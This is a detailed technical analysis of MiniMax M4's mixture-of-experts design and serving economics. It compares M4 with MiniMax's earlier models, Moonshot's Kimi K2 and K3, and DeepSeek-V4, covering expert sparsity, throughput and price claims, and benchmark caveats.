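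MiniMax estimates that SSD storage costs $1.25 per gigabyte, 99.4% less than HBM. At that price, the record of a million-token conversation would need about $22 of SSD space, compared with $3,800 of HBM. The 99.4% saving applies only to data moved to SSD, and the expert weights, which take up far more HBM, stay where they are. The whole service benefits because each decoding chip can handle more simultaneous requests, as 杨 (2026) explains in *MiniMax 开源 MFlashKV*. In the 24-chip example, keeping only the index in HBM would raise the limit from 36 conversations of a million tokens each to about 300, before subtracting the room taken by the cache of frequent blocks.

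MiniMax could not do the same with the experts. The laptop software DeepInfer-Mac fetches experts from storage as it needs them, which works for one user. A server with 1,000 tokens in its batch uses nearly every expert in every pass, so it would have to read 2.7 TB from SSDs for each token it gives a user. Conversations suit slow storage because, for each token, the server reads only a tiny part of a record that no other user needs.

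### The throughput claim

MiniMax says that M4 produces 1,589 tokens per second on each 950DT chip while every user receives 100 tokens per second. According to its launch post, this is three times the throughput of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 on the GB300, even though the 950DT has 50% of the GB300's HBM and 13% of its computing power.

The first number is plausible. It means each chip serves about 16 users and, if each pass yields one token per user, completes a pass every 10 milliseconds. A 950DT can read at most 40 GB in that time, so reading all of M4's weights would take at least 69 chips working together at 8 bits, or 35 at 4 bits. With 69 chips, the batch would be about 1,100 tokens, large enough to use nearly every expert. Huawei designed the 950DT for systems of up to 8,192 chips, so groups of this size are realistic. Techniques that produce several tokens per pass would reduce the number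 of chips needed.

The comparison with 13% of the computing power is less impressive than it sounds. That figure matches the chips' 4-bit speeds, and at 8 bits the 950DT has 20% of the GB300's computing power. More importantly, producing 1,589 tokens per second takes only about 0.2 quadrillion operations per second, a fifth of what the 950DT can do at 8 bits and 4% of what the GB300 can. Most of the GB300's extra computing power would go unused in this task. Memory bandwidth matters more for decoding, and the 950DT has half as much as the GB300.

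A threefold lead would still be a strong result for a chip with half the bandwidth, but the two setups differ in model, chip and software, so it's unclear how much of the lead comes from M4's design. Testing M4 on the GB300, or Kimi K3.1 on the 950DT, would help separate the effects of these differences.

MiniMax measured its own system and took the Kimi figures from SemiAnalysis's public benchmark. A developer can spend months tuning its own model for one chip, whereas a rival's public results depend on how well general-purpose software has been optimized for it so far. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a hundredfold improvement in 26 days, so a threefold difference could shrink a lot after a few software updates.

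The lead over Kimi K3.1 also doesn't extend to every rival. *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals* (Downing, 2026) describes the result as a match for other models on the GB300. Park notes that above about 130 tokens per second per user, M4's throughput on the 950DT falls below that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 on the GB300.

All systems lose throughput as they serve each user faster, because faster passes leave room for fewer users. In SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 428B*, one Nvidia B200 chip running M4's predecessor handles 5,518 tokens per second when each user gets 148, but only 831 when each gets 432. M4 on the 950DT seems to lose throughput sooner than its rivals on the GB300, and the 950DT's lower bandwidth is a likely reason. Artificial Analysis measured M4's output through MiniMax's API at 146 tokens per second, a speed at which the rivals already have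 higher throughput. If MiniMax serves those requests from 950DTs, each chip probably handles well below 1,589 tokens per second.

Long conversations should reduce the number too. Although attention reads only 2,048 tokens per layer, the indexer must read its keys for the whole conversation. For 16 users with a million tokens each, those keys would total about 35 GB per pass at 8 bits, almost as much as a 950DT can read in 10 milliseconds.

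MiniMax's launch post also says that MSA2 raises prefill throughput by 4.48 times and decoding throughput by 8 times. These gains apply only to the attention kernel, the code that carries out attention on the selected tokens. Both Park and 中国宁波网's *全新模型发布 国产大模型迎来新突破*, a reprint of a Chinese state-media article, describe the figures as kernel test results. Park adds that the tests left out the indexer and the selection of blocks, and measured operations per second. This measure favors a design in which 128 heads reuse one stored vector, because such a design does more operations for each byte it reads. If the kernel took up 20% of decoding time, making it eight times faster would speed up decoding overall by only about 21%.

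### Cheap tokens and the price of a task

MiniMax charges $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.10 per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis. The medians among models it considers comparable are $2.00 and $10.00. Input cached from an earlier request is discounted 94%, to about $0.05 per million tokens.

M4's output price could be sustainable if the throughput claim is roughly right. At 1,589 tokens per second, a chip produces 5.7 million tokens per hour, which sell for about $18. A GB300, a more powerful chip, rents for $5 per hour at retail, according to SemiAnalysis. MiniMax also has to pay for prefill and for hours when demand is low, but the margin leaves some room for both.

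The cost of a finished task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. M4 scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations, against a median of 43. It generated 143 million output tokens in the process, about twice the median of 71.1 million. M4's output tokens are 69% cheaper than the median, but because it uses more of them, its output bill of about $443 is only 38% lower than the $711 for a model with the median price and output length.

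M4 took in 13.9 billion input tokens during the evaluation, nearly a hundred for each one it wrote. Many of the tasks are agentic, meaning that the model calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. Each new request normally includes the whole conversation so far. M4's input would cost about $11,100 at full price, or about $670 if all of it came from the cache, and either amount is more than the cost of the output. For long agent sessions, the share of input that comes from the cache can affect the bill more than the advertised output price.

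Artificial Analysis puts M4's average cost at $1.74 per task, the 38th lowest of 98 models. One would expect a better rank from its token prices.

The extra tokens also make M4 slower. It averages 16.9 minutes per task, against a median of 12.9, and takes almost a minute to produce the first token of its answer. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 measured about 120 tokens per second in MiniMax Code, yet some complex jobs took 40 to 50 minutes (*新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？*, 2026). A user reviewing M4 on the site Huxiu praised its value for money but complained that it takes ten minutes or more to make a web page because it thinks for so long (*测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧*, 2026).

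M4 can finish some tasks sooner than similar models despite its long thinking, since a model that makes fewer mistakes may need fewer attempts. 爱范儿 asked it to build a ticketing page with a 3D view from nearly 50,000 stadium seats. M4 took an hour and a half, while another Chinese model of similar size took three and a half hours with the same instructions. This was one informal trial, so Artificial Analysis's average is a better guide to how long a typical task will take.

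### Benchmark results

MiniMax's technical report compares M4 with other models on 30 benchmarks. M4 has the best score of any open-weight model on 27 of them, and Kimi K3.1 Pro leads on the other three, according to Park. The best closed models are well ahead on some demanding programming tests. On FrontierCode-AA 2.0, M4 scores 33.0 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 48.8. On SWE-Marathon, M4 scores 44.0 and a closed model scores 73.3.

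Park points out that some of the comparisons use unequal conditions:

- **Code Arena:** M4's score comes from an automatic evaluation, while its rivals' scores come from human votes.
- **OSWorld:** the score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from a different set of tasks.
- **Two finance benchmarks:** MiniMax's own M3.1-Flash model graded the answers.

The OSWorld problem affects only the comparison with a closed model, so it doesn't change the count of 27. The other problems affect three benchmarks. Even if M4 led on all three only because of the test conditions, it would still lead the open-weight models on 24 of 30.

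MiniMax chose the benchmarks and reported the results itself, which is a bigger reason for caution. On Artificial Analysis's index, which uses the same evaluations for every model, M4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are tied at 47, according to the Huxiu review, and the eleven models above them are all closed. That supports MiniMax's claim that M4 is among the best open-weight models, but it puts M4 much closer to Kimi than the 27 wins to 3 in MiniMax's results.

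## MiniMax's earlier models: from 10% of parameters active to 2.4%

M4 uses a smaller share of its parameters per token than any of MiniMax's earlier flagship models. The share fell from 10% in Text-01 to 4.3% in M2, rose to 5.4% in M3, and then fell to 2.4% in M4.

| | Text-01 and M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters (billions) | 456 | 229.9 | 428 | 2,740 |
| Active parameters (billions) | 45.9 | 9.8 | 23 | 66 |
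| Active share | 10.1% | 4.3% | 5.4% | 2.4% |
| MoE layers | 80 | 62 | 57 | 64 |
| Routed experts per MoE layer | 32 | 256 | 128 | 384 |
| Routed experts per token (top-*k*) | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Expert sparsity | 16 | 32 | 32 | 96 |
| Hidden width | 6,144 | 3,072 | 6,144 | 7,168 |
| Expert inner width | 9,216 | 1,536 | 3,072 | 5,120 |
| Parameters per expert (millions) | 170 | 14 | 57 | 110 |

The expert sizes, and the inner widths for M2 and M4, are calculated from each model's idle parameters divided by its number of idle experts. MiniMax has published the expert widths of Text-01 and M3, so the method can be checked on those two models. It gives 171 million parameters per expert for Text-01 and 57.2 million for M3, within about 1% of the 169.9 million and 56.6 million that the published widths imply if each expert has three matrices.

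### Text-01 and M1: sized to fit one machine

MiniMax released Text-01 in January 2025. According to its technical paper, *MiniMax-01* (2025), the company wanted the model to run on a single machine with eight 80 GB chips, because traffic between machines slows a model down. At one byte per parameter, a model with fewer than 500 billion parameters fits in the machine's 640 GB and leaves room for a conversation of a million tokens. MiniMax therefore set 500 billion as a ceiling and looked for the sizes that would give the lowest loss within its training budget:

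$$\min_{P_{\text{all}},\,P_{\text{act}}} L(P_{\text{all}}, P_{\text{act}}, T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_{\text{compute}} < C, \quad P_{\text{all}} < 500\ \text{billion}$$

Here *L* is the loss, *P*<sub>all</sub> and *P*<sub>act</sub> are the total and active parameter counts, *T* is the number of training tokens, and *C* is the compute budget.

To predict the loss, MiniMax trained small models with 16, 32 or 64 experts and between 44 million and 1.2 billion active parameters. Existing formulas for predicting loss from size and data were less reliable on a larger model with 9.3 billion parameters. MiniMax fitted a new formula with an extra term for the product of active parameters and training tokens, and used it to arrive at 45.9 billion active parameters out of 456 billion.

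The limit on total parameters favors a high active share, because a company with spare compute then has to use more parameters per token or train for longer. Text-01's 10% therefore partly reflects the memory of one machine in 2025 and is weak evidence about the best level of sparsity. MiniMax dropped this limit for M4, whose 8-bit weights would fill more than four such machines.

Text-01's experts are the largest in the table, and their size made training awkward. Splitting an expert across several chips left each chip with too little arithmetic for the data it moved. Keeping the experts whole used so much memory that MiniMax had to divide the layers among more chips.

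To balance the load across experts, Text-01 used an auxiliary loss and capped the number of tokens each expert could accept, discarding any over the cap. The load also varied between groups of chips, so MiniMax had the groups share their token counts before sending tokens to experts, which reduced the number of discarded tokens.

M1, released in June 2025, has the same layout. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes how the company trained Text-01 on another 7.5 trillion tokens chosen for their reasoning content and turned it into a model that reasons at length before answering.

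### M2: many small experts

M2 has half of Text-01's total parameters and about a fifth of its active ones. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes this design with the slogan "mini activations can unleash maximum real-world intelligence". The practical reason for activating fewer parameters is to lower the cost per token, which agents' long tasks make a bottleneck in both training and everyday service.

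Each of the 62 layers has 256 routed experts and sends each token to eight of them. Each expert is a twelfth the size of one in Text-01, so a token uses 7 billion parameters in routed experts, down from 27 billion, even though it goes to eight experts per layer instead of two. M2.7, the latest model in the series, keeps this layout, according to NVIDIA's *MiniMax M2.7*.

M2 also replaced the softmax in Text-01's router with a sigmoid, so several experts can score highly at once. MiniMax reports that this made routing change more smoothly during training. M2 also adds a bias to each expert's score. MiniMax trains these biases together with the other parameters, whereas the usual method adjusts them by a fixed rule after each batch. The biases allowed MiniMax to greatly reduce the auxiliary loss.

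To test smaller experts, MiniMax trained two models with 17.8 billion total and 2 billion active parameters on 500 billion tokens each. One had 32 experts per layer and used two per token, as Text-01 does. The other split the same capacity into 128 experts and used eight.

| Benchmark | 32 experts, top-2 | 128 experts, top-8 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 19.6 | 24.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 29.7 | 32.5 |
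| KorBench (reasoning) | 14.1 | 14.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 39.8 | 40.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 27.4 | 27.8 |

Smaller experts scored higher on all five benchmarks, but only the MATH result is strong evidence. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a 2.8-point gain means about five more solved. Both ARC-Challenge scores are close to the 25% that guessing would give on four-choice questions. Raschka concludes that smaller experts can help at a fixed compute budget and that the gain depends on the task, which seems about right.

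Both models in the experiment have an expert sparsity of 16, half of M2's. The results therefore support M2's use of small experts but not its greater sparsity, and they don't show how small the active share should be.

MiniMax defends the small active count by citing M2.7's benchmark scores, which it says match those of systems that use ten times as much computation per step. That ratio is hard to check because the developers of those systems don't publish their active parameter counts. M2.7 comes close to them on some programming tests. It scores 56.2 on SWE-bench Pro, where four leading closed models score between 54.2 and 57.7. It is further behind on tests of broad knowledge, scoring 81.8 on MMLU-Pro, where the closed models score between 87.3 and 91.2. A model with only 230 billion parameters may store less knowledge, though differences in training data could also explain the gap.

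MiniMax also dropped Text-01's unusual attention design in M2. Seven of every eight layers in Text-01 used lightning attention, which requires computation proportional to the length of the text instead of its square. This design looked as good as full attention on standard benchmarks, but at larger scale MiniMax found clear weaknesses in reasoning that combines several pieces of information. For M2, the company also tried layers in which each token attends only to nearby tokens. On one retrieval test, this made no difference at 32,000 tokens but lowered the score from 90 to 72 at 128,000. MiniMax used full attention in every layer of M2 and accepted a context of 192,000 tokens, down from Text-01's million.

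### M3: 128 experts and a higher active share

MiniMax released M3 on 1 June 2026. Its configuration file, which SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3* transcribes, lists 60 layers, the first three of them dense. Each of the other 57 has 128 routed experts, of which each token uses four, and one shared expert.

M3's parameter count confirms that it has 128 experts per layer. Each expert has 56.6 million parameters, so 57 layers of 128 experts hold 413 billion, which leaves 14 billion of M3's 427 billion for everything else. With 256 experts per layer, as in M2, the routed experts alone would hold 826 billion.

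M3 has half as many experts per layer as M2 and uses half as many per token, so expert sparsity stays at 32. Each expert is four times as large. In both models, the routed experts that a token uses hold about 3% of all parameters. The rise in active share comes entirely from the always-active parameters, which make up 1.2% of M2 and 2.4% of M3. In M3, these include about 6.4 billion in attention, which has more heads than in M2 and vectors twice as long, about 3.2 billion in shared experts, and 0.7 billion in dense feed-forward blocks.

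Using fewer and larger experts seems to go against MiniMax's own experiment with M2. MiniMax doesn't discuss the choice in its M3 launch post. One possible reason is that sending each token to four experts instead of eight reduces traffic between chips.

The post focuses on MSA, the sparse attention design that MSA2 replaced in M4. MiniMax says MSA matched full attention on most abilities in its tests. MSA also brought back the million-token context. At that length, M3 uses one-twentieth as much computation per token as the previous generation.

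M3 keeps the sigmoid router and the expert biases, so M4 probably uses them as well.

### From M3 to M4: more experts, larger experts and more attention

M4 has 6.4 times M3's total parameters and 2.9 times its active ones. For the routed experts, the increase has three parts:

| Change from M3 to M4 | All routed experts | Routed experts used per token |
|---|---|---|
| From 128 to 384 experts per layer, still top-4 | × 3 | no change |
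| From 57 to 110 million parameters per expert | × 1.94 | × 1.94 |
| From 57 to 64 MoE layers | × 1.12 | × 1.12 |
| Combined | × 6.55 | × 2.18 |

Adding experts was the biggest source of growth and the only one of these changes that made the model sparser. If M4 had kept M3's 128 experts per layer, it would have about 940 billion parameters, and the same 66 billion active parameters would be 7.0% of the total, a higher share than M3's.

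MiniMax could also have tripled the number of experts in M3 without changing anything else, which would have produced a model with about 1.25 trillion parameters, 23 billion of them active (1.8%). Instead, it designed M4 to use much more computation per token. M4 has 43 billion more active parameters than M3, and only about 15 billion of those are in routed experts. Attention accounts for roughly 23 billion, if the estimate of 29 billion for M4's attention is right.

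M4 uses about as many routed-expert parameters per token as Text-01 did, 28 billion compared with 27 billion, but its routed experts contain six times as many parameters in total.

### M3's reception and the move to 2.74 trillion

MiniMax reported in its launch post that M3 scored higher than GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on SWE-Bench Pro. The technology site Leiphone tested the model and called it first-rate in the headline of its review, *MiniMax M3 实测* (梁, 2026).

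MiniMax's founder and chief executive, Yan Junjie, has since been much harsher about M3, calling it "very bad" at a company event on 6 December 2026, according to *MiniMax闫俊杰复盘M3失利* (陈, 2026). He blamed how the company was organized, since only one department had been working on language models.

MiniMax had been developing video and image models alongside its language models. Yan said that for the five months before the event, the whole company had worked only on making its models more intelligent. 凤凰网科技's *闫俊杰复盘MiniMax一年* (2026) reports that MiniMax also rebuilt about 80% of its infrastructure over the past year, including its computing clusters, its storage and the sandboxes in which agents practise. The months after M3 were difficult commercially. According to headlines listed by 财新网's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026), MiniMax went more than four months without releasing another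 text model, until October, and its shares traded below their listing price.

Yan didn't blame M3's failure on its size or sparsity, so the failure is not evidence that 428 billion parameters were too few. Work on M4's design also began about a year before the event, well before M3 came out.

MiniMax gives a different reason for M4's scale. In its launch post, the company says larger models can solve more complex problems. Yan made the same argument on 6 December, as 证券时报's *直击MiniMax伙伴日* reports. He said a base model must be large enough before it can take on harder and more valuable problems, such as drug development and robot control. He also described efficiency as a precondition for continued progress, not just a way to save money.

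This differs from the reasons MiniMax gave for the sizes of its earlier models, which were the memory of one machine for Text-01 and the cost per token for M2. It is a reason to build a bigger model, but it doesn't explain why the company stopped at 2.74 trillion parameters or chose 384 experts. Explaining those choices would take a comparison like the one for M2, but between models that differ in sparsity.

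In July 2026, a person with direct knowledge told Reuters that MiniMax was working on a 2.7-trillion-parameter model and might release it in the third quarter, according to The Standard's *China's MiniMax plans to launch giant 2.7 trillion parameter model*. The Decoder's *Chinese AI startup MiniMax plans to open-source a 2.7 trillion parameter model* gave the internal name as M3 Pro and said it could change. On its 26 August results call, MiniMax said it expected M3 Pro to reach about 3 trillion parameters, with more reinforcement learning and more training on long tasks, according to 每日经济新闻's *MiniMax：未来MiniMax M3 Pro的参数规模预计提升至约3T* (2026).

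M4 may be M3 Pro under a new name. The two are close in size, and a company short of compute would be unlikely to train two models this large at the same time. 证券时报 also reported that M4 had finished pre-training, the main stage of learning from text and other data, two months before the event. But neither the launch post nor the reports of Yan's talk connect the two models, so M3 Pro could have been a separate project.

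## Moonshot's Kimi K2 and K3: the case for more sparsity

MiniMax's M2 experiment did not settle how sparse a model should be. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, tested this directly when it designed Kimi K2, released in July 2025 with 1.04 trillion total parameters and 32.6 billion active ones (3.1%). K2 helped make very sparse designs of this size common, and Li uses it as an example of a stage in the history of MoE models called "ultra-sparse scaling". A year later, K2's active count was at the bottom of the range for large open-weight models. Lee, Lee and Alistarh (2026), in *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts*, put that range at 32 to 104 billion active parameters, with totals from about 750 billion to 2.8 trillion.

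K2 follows the design of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, according to Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). Moonshot kept DeepSeek's 61 layers, eight routed experts per token and single shared expert. It raised the number of routed experts per layer from 256 to 384, halved the attention heads from 128 to 64, and cut the dense layers from three to one. It also dropped expert grouping, so K2's router can pick any eight of the 384 experts. The total parameter count rose by about half, while the active count fell from 37 billion to 32.6 billion.

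### How much compute sparsity saved

To choose the number of experts, Moonshot trained a series of small models that each used eight routed experts and one shared expert per token. When comparing sparsity levels, it changed only the number of experts to choose from and kept the number of active parameters fixed. It tried expert sparsities of 8, 16, 32, 48 and 64, which correspond to between 64 and 512 experts per layer.

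At the same training compute, models with more experts consistently had a lower loss. Moonshot also turned the result around and worked out how much compute each design would need to reach a loss of 1.5 on text held back from training:

| Expert sparsity | Routed experts per layer | Training compute for the same loss (sparsity 48 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 1.69 |
| 16 | 128 | 1.39 |
| 32 | 256 | 1.15 |
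| 48 | 384 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 512 | no figure given |

Raising sparsity from 8 to 16 cuts compute by 18%, and going from 16 to 32 cuts it by another 17%. Going from 32 to 48, a little more than half a doubling, cuts it by 13%. The saving per doubling therefore doesn't shrink over this range, but each doubling takes twice as many new experts as the one before. In the table's units, the first 64 extra experts save 0.30, the next 128 save 0.24, and the last 128 save 0.15.

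Sparsity rises from 32 in DeepSeek-V3 to 48 in K2. By Moonshot's own measure, this increase cuts training compute by 13%, but it requires keeping 50% more experts in memory.

Moonshot stopped at 48 because higher sparsity makes the infrastructure more complex, and it wanted to balance performance against cost. It doesn't quantify that cost, but the model's dimensions give some indication. Each of K2's experts has an inner width of 2,048, which works out to about 44 million parameters. Going to 512 experts per layer would have added about 340 billion parameters, making the model about a third larger. If the trend in the table continued, this would have saved 8 or 9% of the training compute.

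The experiments are limited by their small scale. Each used around 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> operations, thousands of times fewer than K2's own training run. They also measured loss rather than performance on tasks, and didn't account for memory use or traffic between chips.

Moonshot ran a similar test on attention heads and found that doubling their number lowered the loss by only 0.5% to 1.2%. For a text of 128,000 tokens, going from 64 heads to 128 would have raised the computation K2 needs to generate answers by 83%. Moonshot decided that adding experts was a better use of computation than adding heads.

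M4 has 128 attention heads, the number Moonshot rejected. But Moonshot's 83% figure is for heads that attend to the whole text, so it doesn't apply to M4's sparse attention.

### Kimi K3: more experts that read a shorter vector

Lee and colleagues note that Moonshot kept K2's size for Kimi K2.5, which has 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Moonshot launched the much larger Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to a Substack summary of the K3 technical report, the model has 2.78 trillion parameters, 104.2 billion of them active. Moonshot's model card lists 93 layers, one of them dense. Each MoE layer has two shared experts and 896 routed experts, and each token uses 16 of the routed ones.

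Expert sparsity therefore rose from 48 in K2 to 56 in K3, but the share of parameters that are active also rose, from 3.1% to 3.7%, so K3 is less sparse than K2 by that measure.

Before Moonshot disclosed K3's active parameter count, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated it at 50 billion, which was too low. Dividing 2.8 trillion by 56 gives the same figure, but that treats the whole model as routed experts. By our calculation, the 16 routed experts in each layer account for about 49 billion active parameters. The other 56 billion or so are always active, including 12 billion in the shared experts.

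The main change in K3's expert layers is a technique called LatentMoE, which researchers at the chip company Nvidia described in *LatentMoE* (2026). In an ordinary MoE layer, traffic between chips grows with the number of experts used, as Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes. To limit it, K3 first compresses each token's vector to half its length. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running the model faster, sets out the steps for one token:

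1. The router reads the full vector of 7,168 numbers and scores each of the 896 experts with a sigmoid. It adds a bias to each score and picks the 16 highest.
2. A matrix that all the routed experts share compresses the vector to 3,584 numbers.
3. The 16 chosen experts process the short vector. The layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the original scores without the biases.
4. The layer rescales the sum to a standard size, and a second shared matrix expands it back to 7,168 numbers.
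5. The layer adds the outputs of the two shared experts, which read the full vector.

In symbols, leaving out the vector that came in:

$$y = W_{\text{up}}\,\text{Norm}\!\left(\sum_{i \in K} g_i\,E_i(W_{\text{down}}\,x)\right) + S_1(x) + S_2(x)$$

Here *W*<sub>down</sub> and *W*<sub>up</sub> are the compressing and expanding matrices, and *S*<sub>1</sub> and *S*<sub>2</sub> are the shared experts.

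Halving the vector halves both the size of an expert and the traffic it causes. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) shows that a designer can then have twice as many experts and use twice as many per token without increasing total expert size or traffic. Each layer sends out 57,344 numbers per token in both K2 (8 × 7,168) and K3 (16 × 3,584). However, the routed experts never receive the full vector, so they can't use anything the compression discards. The two matrices also add about 5 billion always-active parameters.

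Applied to K2, this trade would give 768 experts per layer and top-16 routing, with the expert sparsity still at 48. Moonshot then made three further changes:

| Change | All routed experts | Routed experts used per token |
|---|---|---|
| From 768 to 896 experts per layer | × 1.17 | no change |
| Inner width from 2,048 to 3,072 | × 1.5 | × 1.5 |
| From 60 to 92 MoE layers | × 1.53 | × 1.53 |
| Combined | × 2.7 | × 2.3 |

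Only the first change, the smallest of the three, made the model sparser. Most of K3's growth over K2 came from additional layers and wider experts, whereas most of M4's growth over M3 came from additional experts.

In the abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot estimates that K3 converts training compute into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. That figure also includes gains from new attention, better data and a refined training recipe, so it doesn't measure the effect of sparsity alone. If the trend from the K2 experiments still held, raising sparsity from 48 to 56 would account for a gain of only about 5%.

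Moonshot changed attention in K3 at least as much as it changed the experts. In 69 layers, K3 uses Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size running summary instead of a record of every earlier token. The other 24 layers still attend to the whole preceding text. MiniMax moved in the opposite direction, abandoning a similar mixture after Text-01. K3 also lets each layer draw directly on the outputs of much earlier layers. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that this adds about 4% overhead when training the model and 2% when running it, for a small but consistent improvement.

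### Keeping 896 experts stable and busy

Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes routing and optimization as "first-order challenges" at this level of sparsity. One problem is that a token's vector passes through a longer chain of multiplications than in an ordinary MoE layer, so a few values can grow out of control. The rescaling in step 4 helps prevent this. Moonshot also replaced the usual non-linear function inside the experts with one whose output stays between −100 and 100.

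The other problem is balancing the load across experts. With 896 experts and top-16 routing, each expert should receive one token in 56. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* says the traditional balance loss becomes very hard to tune with so many experts. DeepSeek-V3 instead used biases adjusted by a fixed step, but small steps correct an imbalance slowly and large ones overshoot.

Moonshot's method, Quantile Balancing, calculates the size of the correction, or bias, from the experts' scores. For each token, it finds the score an expert has to beat to be chosen and subtracts this cutoff from each expert's score to get a margin. It then uses each expert's margins across the whole batch of tokens to set a bias that leaves just that expert's fair share of tokens above the cutoff.

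Take a made-up layer with eight experts and top-2 routing, so that each expert should get a quarter of the tokens. For a batch of eight tokens, one expert has these margins:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

Five margins are positive, so the expert gets five tokens when it should get two. A bias of −0.65 leaves only tokens 1 and 2 above the cutoff. Quantile Balancing finds that bias in one calculation, while a method with a fixed step of 0.01 would need 65 updates. In practice, the other experts' biases change at the same time, which moves the cutoffs, so the software repeats the calculation at every training step.

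To approximate the value, each machine sorts its margins into 1,000 bins per expert, and the system adds up the counts. This requires only one exchange of whole numbers per layer, whereas finding the exact value would mean comparing margins for millions of tokens across many machines.

Even when the experts are balanced overall, a single batch can send more tokens to the experts on one chip than to those on another. *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes Moonshot's remedy, a training system called MoonEP that copies busy experts onto other chips as needed, so that every chip processes the same number of token assignments. Moonshot proved that this even split is always possible if each chip has room for as many temporary copies as it has experts of its own. On 32 chips, for example, each would hold 28 of a layer's experts and need space for at most 28 copies.

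### K3.1 Pro

Moonshot unveiled K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a version of K3 with further training after the main stage. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and the model's repository, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* (Moonshot AI), again lists 2.8 trillion parameters.

The main architectural change Raschka identifies is in attention. The 24 layers that used to attend to the whole text now use DeepSeek Sparse Attention, in which a small indexer selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens. M4 applies the same limit in all 68 layers.

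### M4 beside K2 and K3

| | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 | MiniMax M4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters (billions) | 1,040 | 2,780 | 2,740 |
| Active parameters (billions) | 32.6 | 104.2 | 66 |
| Active share | 3.1% | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| MoE layers | 60 | 92 | 64 |
| Routed experts per MoE layer | 384 | 896 | 384 |
| Routed experts per token (top-*k*) | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| Expert sparsity | 48 | 56 | 96 |
| Hidden width | 7,168 | 7,168 | 7,168 |
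| Length of the vector each routed expert reads | 7,168 | 3,584 | 7,168 |
| Expert inner width | 2,048 | 3,072 | 5,120 |
| Parameters per routed expert (millions) | 44 | 33 | 110 |
| Active parameters in routed experts (billions) | 21 | 49 | 28 |
| Always-active parameters (billions) | 11 | 56 | 38 |

The last three rows are calculations for all three models, as is M4's inner width.

M4 has the same number of routed experts per layer as K2 and the same hidden width, but each expert is two and a half times as wide and each token uses half as many. As a result, M4's routed experts hold 2.7 times as many parameters as K2's, but a token uses only 1.3 times as many of them. M4 has over three times as many parameters that every token uses, mainly because its attention is larger.

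The shared dimensions are weak evidence that MiniMax took anything from K2. A hidden width of 7,168 is common among large models. A.X K2, an unrelated model with 688 billion parameters, has the same width and also K2's expert width of 2,048. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) does credit Moonshot's findings, but for the choice of 64 attention heads rather than for these widths. K3 is also unlikely to have prompted M4's size, since MiniMax's 2.7-trillion-parameter model was already in development when K3 came out, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*.

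K3's expert sparsity is between K2's and M4's, but much closer to K2's. K3 has almost the same number of total parameters as M4, so it needs about as much memory at the same precision, but it uses 58% more parameters per token. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3 at launch, nearly five times what MiniMax charges for M4. The difference in active parameters can explain only a small part of that price gap.

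The two companies also found different ways to limit traffic between chips. Moonshot shortened the vectors and sends each one to many small experts, while MiniMax sends full vectors to a few large experts. MiniMax's approach creates less traffic. M4 sends at most 28,672 numbers per token in each layer, half as many as K3. Over all its MoE layers, K3 sends 5.3 million numbers per token, nearly three times as many as M4. Moonshot recommends running K3 on systems that connect at least 64 chips with fast links. In return for the extra traffic, K3 gets a finer choice of experts, which MiniMax's own M2 experiment suggests has some benefit.

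Moonshot's experiments partly support M4's higher sparsity. If the K2 trend continued, doubling expert sparsity from 48 to 96 would cut the training compute needed for a given loss by roughly a fifth. But Moonshot tested no sparsity above 64, and all its models used eight routed experts per token. MiniMax reached 96 by using fewer and wider experts, and the reduced choice of experts could cancel part of the gain. After another year of work, Moonshot raised sparsity only from 48 to 56, in a model nearly three times the size.

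## DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion active

DeepSeek has gone further than Moonshot in expert sparsity. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an expert sparsity of 64, twice that of DeepSeek-V3 and equal to the highest level in Moonshot's K2 experiments. The model has 1.6 trillion total parameters, of which 49 billion (3.1%) are active, according to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek also trained a smaller model, V4-Flash, with nearly the same design, and published the weights of both.

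| | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters (billions) | 284 | 1,600 |
| Active parameters (billions) | 13 | 49 |
| Active share | 4.6% | 3.1% |
| Layers, all of them MoE | 43 | 61 |
| Routed experts per layer | 256 | 384 |
| Routed experts per token (top-*k*) | 6 | 6 |
| Expert sparsity | 43 | 64 |
| Hidden width | 4,096 | 7,168 |
| Expert inner width | 2,048 | 3,072 |
| Parameters per expert (millions) | 25 | 66 |

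The active shares, expert sparsities and expert sizes are calculations. Each layer also has one shared expert.

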